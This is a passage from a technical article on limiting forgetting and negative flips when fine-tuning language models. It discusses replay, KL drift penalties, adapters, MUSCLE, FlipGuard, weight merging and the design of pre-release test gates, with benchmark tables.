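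The result is promising but weaker than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues calculated the correlations for the mathematics training using only the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, which makes a correlation look stronger than it would across all 14. If they used eight subjects, a measured correlation of 0.75 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.95. The score also predicts how much a subject's performance will change, but not whether it will improve or worsen. That matters little here, because nearly every subject got worse, but it would matter if training helped some subjects and harmed others. For RL, the prediction was poor unless they used the features that had actually changed, which can be known only after training.

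Predicting how each subject's score will change may be most useful for deciding which subjects to protect. One team added 220 engineering and law questions to the mathematics data, with answers the model had written before fine-tuning. Engineering, which had lost the most, benefited much more from extra examples than law did. Dividing the 220 questions between the two subjects in proportion to their predicted changes gave balanced results.

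### Adapters, penalties and replay

Many developers hope to limit forgetting by training fewer parameters. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, leaves the original parameters fixed and learns a small correction to each large table of them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, which has 16.8 million entries, an adapter might represent the correction as the product of two thin tables with 131,000 entries in total, less than 1% as many.

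However, an adapter still changes every entry of the large weight matrix it is applied to. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used adapters to train Qwen models on tasks such as simplifying text and writing headlines. The adapters had less than 0.5% as many parameters as the models, but the models' general abilities could collapse after a short training run on a small dataset.

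Their remedy combines two older methods. A drift penalty adds the KL divergence from the reference model to the loss, and replay mixes material from earlier training into the new data. Few developers publish their original training text, so the team substituted ordinary web text. They report that the combination preserved general knowledge without making the new tasks harder to learn. In full fine-tuning, the penalty increases computation by about half. With an adapter it adds little, because the reference model is already in memory. Replaying one web text for every training example doubles the computation.

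*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) calls replay the most widely adopted defence against forgetting, and cites a result by Kotha and Liang in which replay also improved learning of the target task. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that replay significantly reduced forgetting, but it measured forgetting by how well the model predicts general web text, a measure that is itself a broad average.

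A language model can also generate its own replay data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a tiny model on four tasks in turn, including addition and sorting digits. With ordinary training, the model forgot each task as it learned the next. When they also trained it on examples of the old tasks that it had generated itself, it forgot none of them.

They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. To get replay text, they gave the model only the marker that starts a text and let it write the rest. Penalising KL divergence on that text almost eliminated forgetting, and so did the same penalty on another model's public training data. Ordinary next-token training on that public data made forgetting worse than no replay at all, perhaps because the model had to learn another kind of text.

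Marek and colleagues measure drift on text like the old training data, so Luo and colleagues' objection to penalties based only on the new task doesn't apply to this method. In a separate experiment with a 205-million-parameter model trained on mathematics, the method also did better than an adapter, which learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning.

Replay can't add capacity to a model that has none left. When Marek and colleagues trained a small model on 17,000 tokens per parameter, it could learn more Spanish only by getting worse at English. They measured forgetting in the Llama experiment by an average of three tests of science, common sense and general knowledge, which would not have shown a loss in instruction following or refusals.

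### Training against negative flips

Two methods try to reduce flips directly. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) addresses the case where a company fine-tunes an adapter for one task and must retrain it when the underlying model changes. The method takes the adapter for the new model and trains it further on the same task. Where the adapter already predicts the right next token, it learns to match the new model's probabilities, and elsewhere it learns to match the old model's.

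| Update | Test | Accuracy without / with MUSCLE | Negative flips without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2 | HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 72.9 / 79.5 | 10.3% / 6.1% |
| Llama 1 to 2 | PIQA (physical common sense) | 74.8 / 79.3 | 11.6% / 7.6% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 48.2 / 50.7 | 5.9% / 4.2% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2 | HellaSwag | 78.0 / 77.9 | 3.1% / 3.3% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5 | GSM8K | 30.0 / 27.0 | 2.0% / 2.0% |

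The paper's headline figure of up to 40% fewer negative flips comes from the first row. The average reduction across all eight multiple-choice comparisons was about 18%. MUSCLE helped most when the old and new models were about equally accurate, and little when the new one was far better. Part of the benefit probably comes from higher accuracy, since a model that gets 6.6 points more accurate will have fewer flips anyway. Echterhoff and colleagues did not compare MUSCLE with the same amount of ordinary extra training or test it on updates that change how a model splits text into tokens.

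*FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for training from human preferences that compares the new model with the old one on each training example. If the old model did better by more than a small margin, the method adds a penalty that pulls the new model back towards it. Otherwise, training is unchanged. In one test with direct preference optimisation, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the old model's answer 39.9% of the time without FlipGuard and 31.9% with it. Applying a penalty to every example did almost as well in that test, at 32.2%, but in most other comparisons FlipGuard led to fewer answers that were worse than the old model's.

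Zhu and colleagues also ran general benchmarks, which show why a method for preventing drops still needs a gate for each domain:

| Benchmark | Before preference training | After | After, with FlipGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science questions) | 74.2 | 76.3 | 78.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 61.0 | 55.5 | 55.6 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 47.0 | 63.9 | 66.5 |
| HellaSwag | 62.5 | 72.7 | 73.7 |
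| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 39.9 | 5.5 | 24.7 |
| Winogrande (resolving pronouns) | 78.3 | 77.7 | 79.9 |
| Average | 60.5 | 58.6 | 63.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's average score. Fine-tuning with FlipGuard raised it and recovered more than half of the loss in mathematics, but the model still scored 15 points lower in mathematics than before fine-tuning, and 5 points lower on MMLU. A release check based on the average would have blocked the ordinary model and passed the FlipGuard one despite these drops.

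### Merging the old model with the new

A developer can also merge two models after training by averaging their parameters:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{reference}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} .$$

Merging needs no old data or further training. Earlier studies had reported good results with it, including less forgetting after training on human feedback. The German clinical models are another example.

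Harmon and colleagues merged three fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models, each with the model it was fine-tuned from, and found the method unreliable. Mixing in even a little of the original model lowered the performance of Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenThinker3, severely for OpenThinker3. The earlier OpenThinker-7B improved slightly overall but got a moderate number of questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly.

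These results contradict the earlier ones less directly than they seem to. Harmon and colleagues merged two checkpoints at a time, whereas earlier work often merged eight or more, and they suspect that their pairs had drifted unusually far apart. Their main figures also compare the merged model with the fine-tuned one, so they mostly show how much of the new skills merging lost, rather than whether it restored old ones. Merging takes little enough compute to be worth trying, but each merged model is a new model and has to go through the release gate.

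### What a gate can't settle

Testing ten domains with 1,100 questions each and five runs per question produces 55,000 answers for every candidate. Scoring that many by program may be affordable, but paying lawyers or doctors to mark them is not. *Test Before You Deploy* notes that organisations have to balance these costs against the speed of releases. A sensible compromise is to run a small test suite for every change and the full one before a release, with most of the expert marking in the domains where errors do the most harm.

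If developers add replay data wherever a test suite shows a loss, the suite's scores will soon recover whether or not neighbouring abilities do. The final check before release therefore needs questions that the training team hasn't seen. Even those questions won't catch drops in abilities that no suite covers, which is a reason to release the model to a few users first and keep the old version ready.

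Some drops are worth accepting. A company that sells a tool for checking tax forms may not care if the tool gets worse at poetry, and a strict limit on that drop could block a better product. The company can decide before training to allow a large drop in poetry, tell buyers about the loss, and send requests unrelated to tax forms to the reference model. It has less freedom to accept drops in how the tool handles requests it should refuse or users in crisis, because people will bring those requests and crises to a tax tool too.
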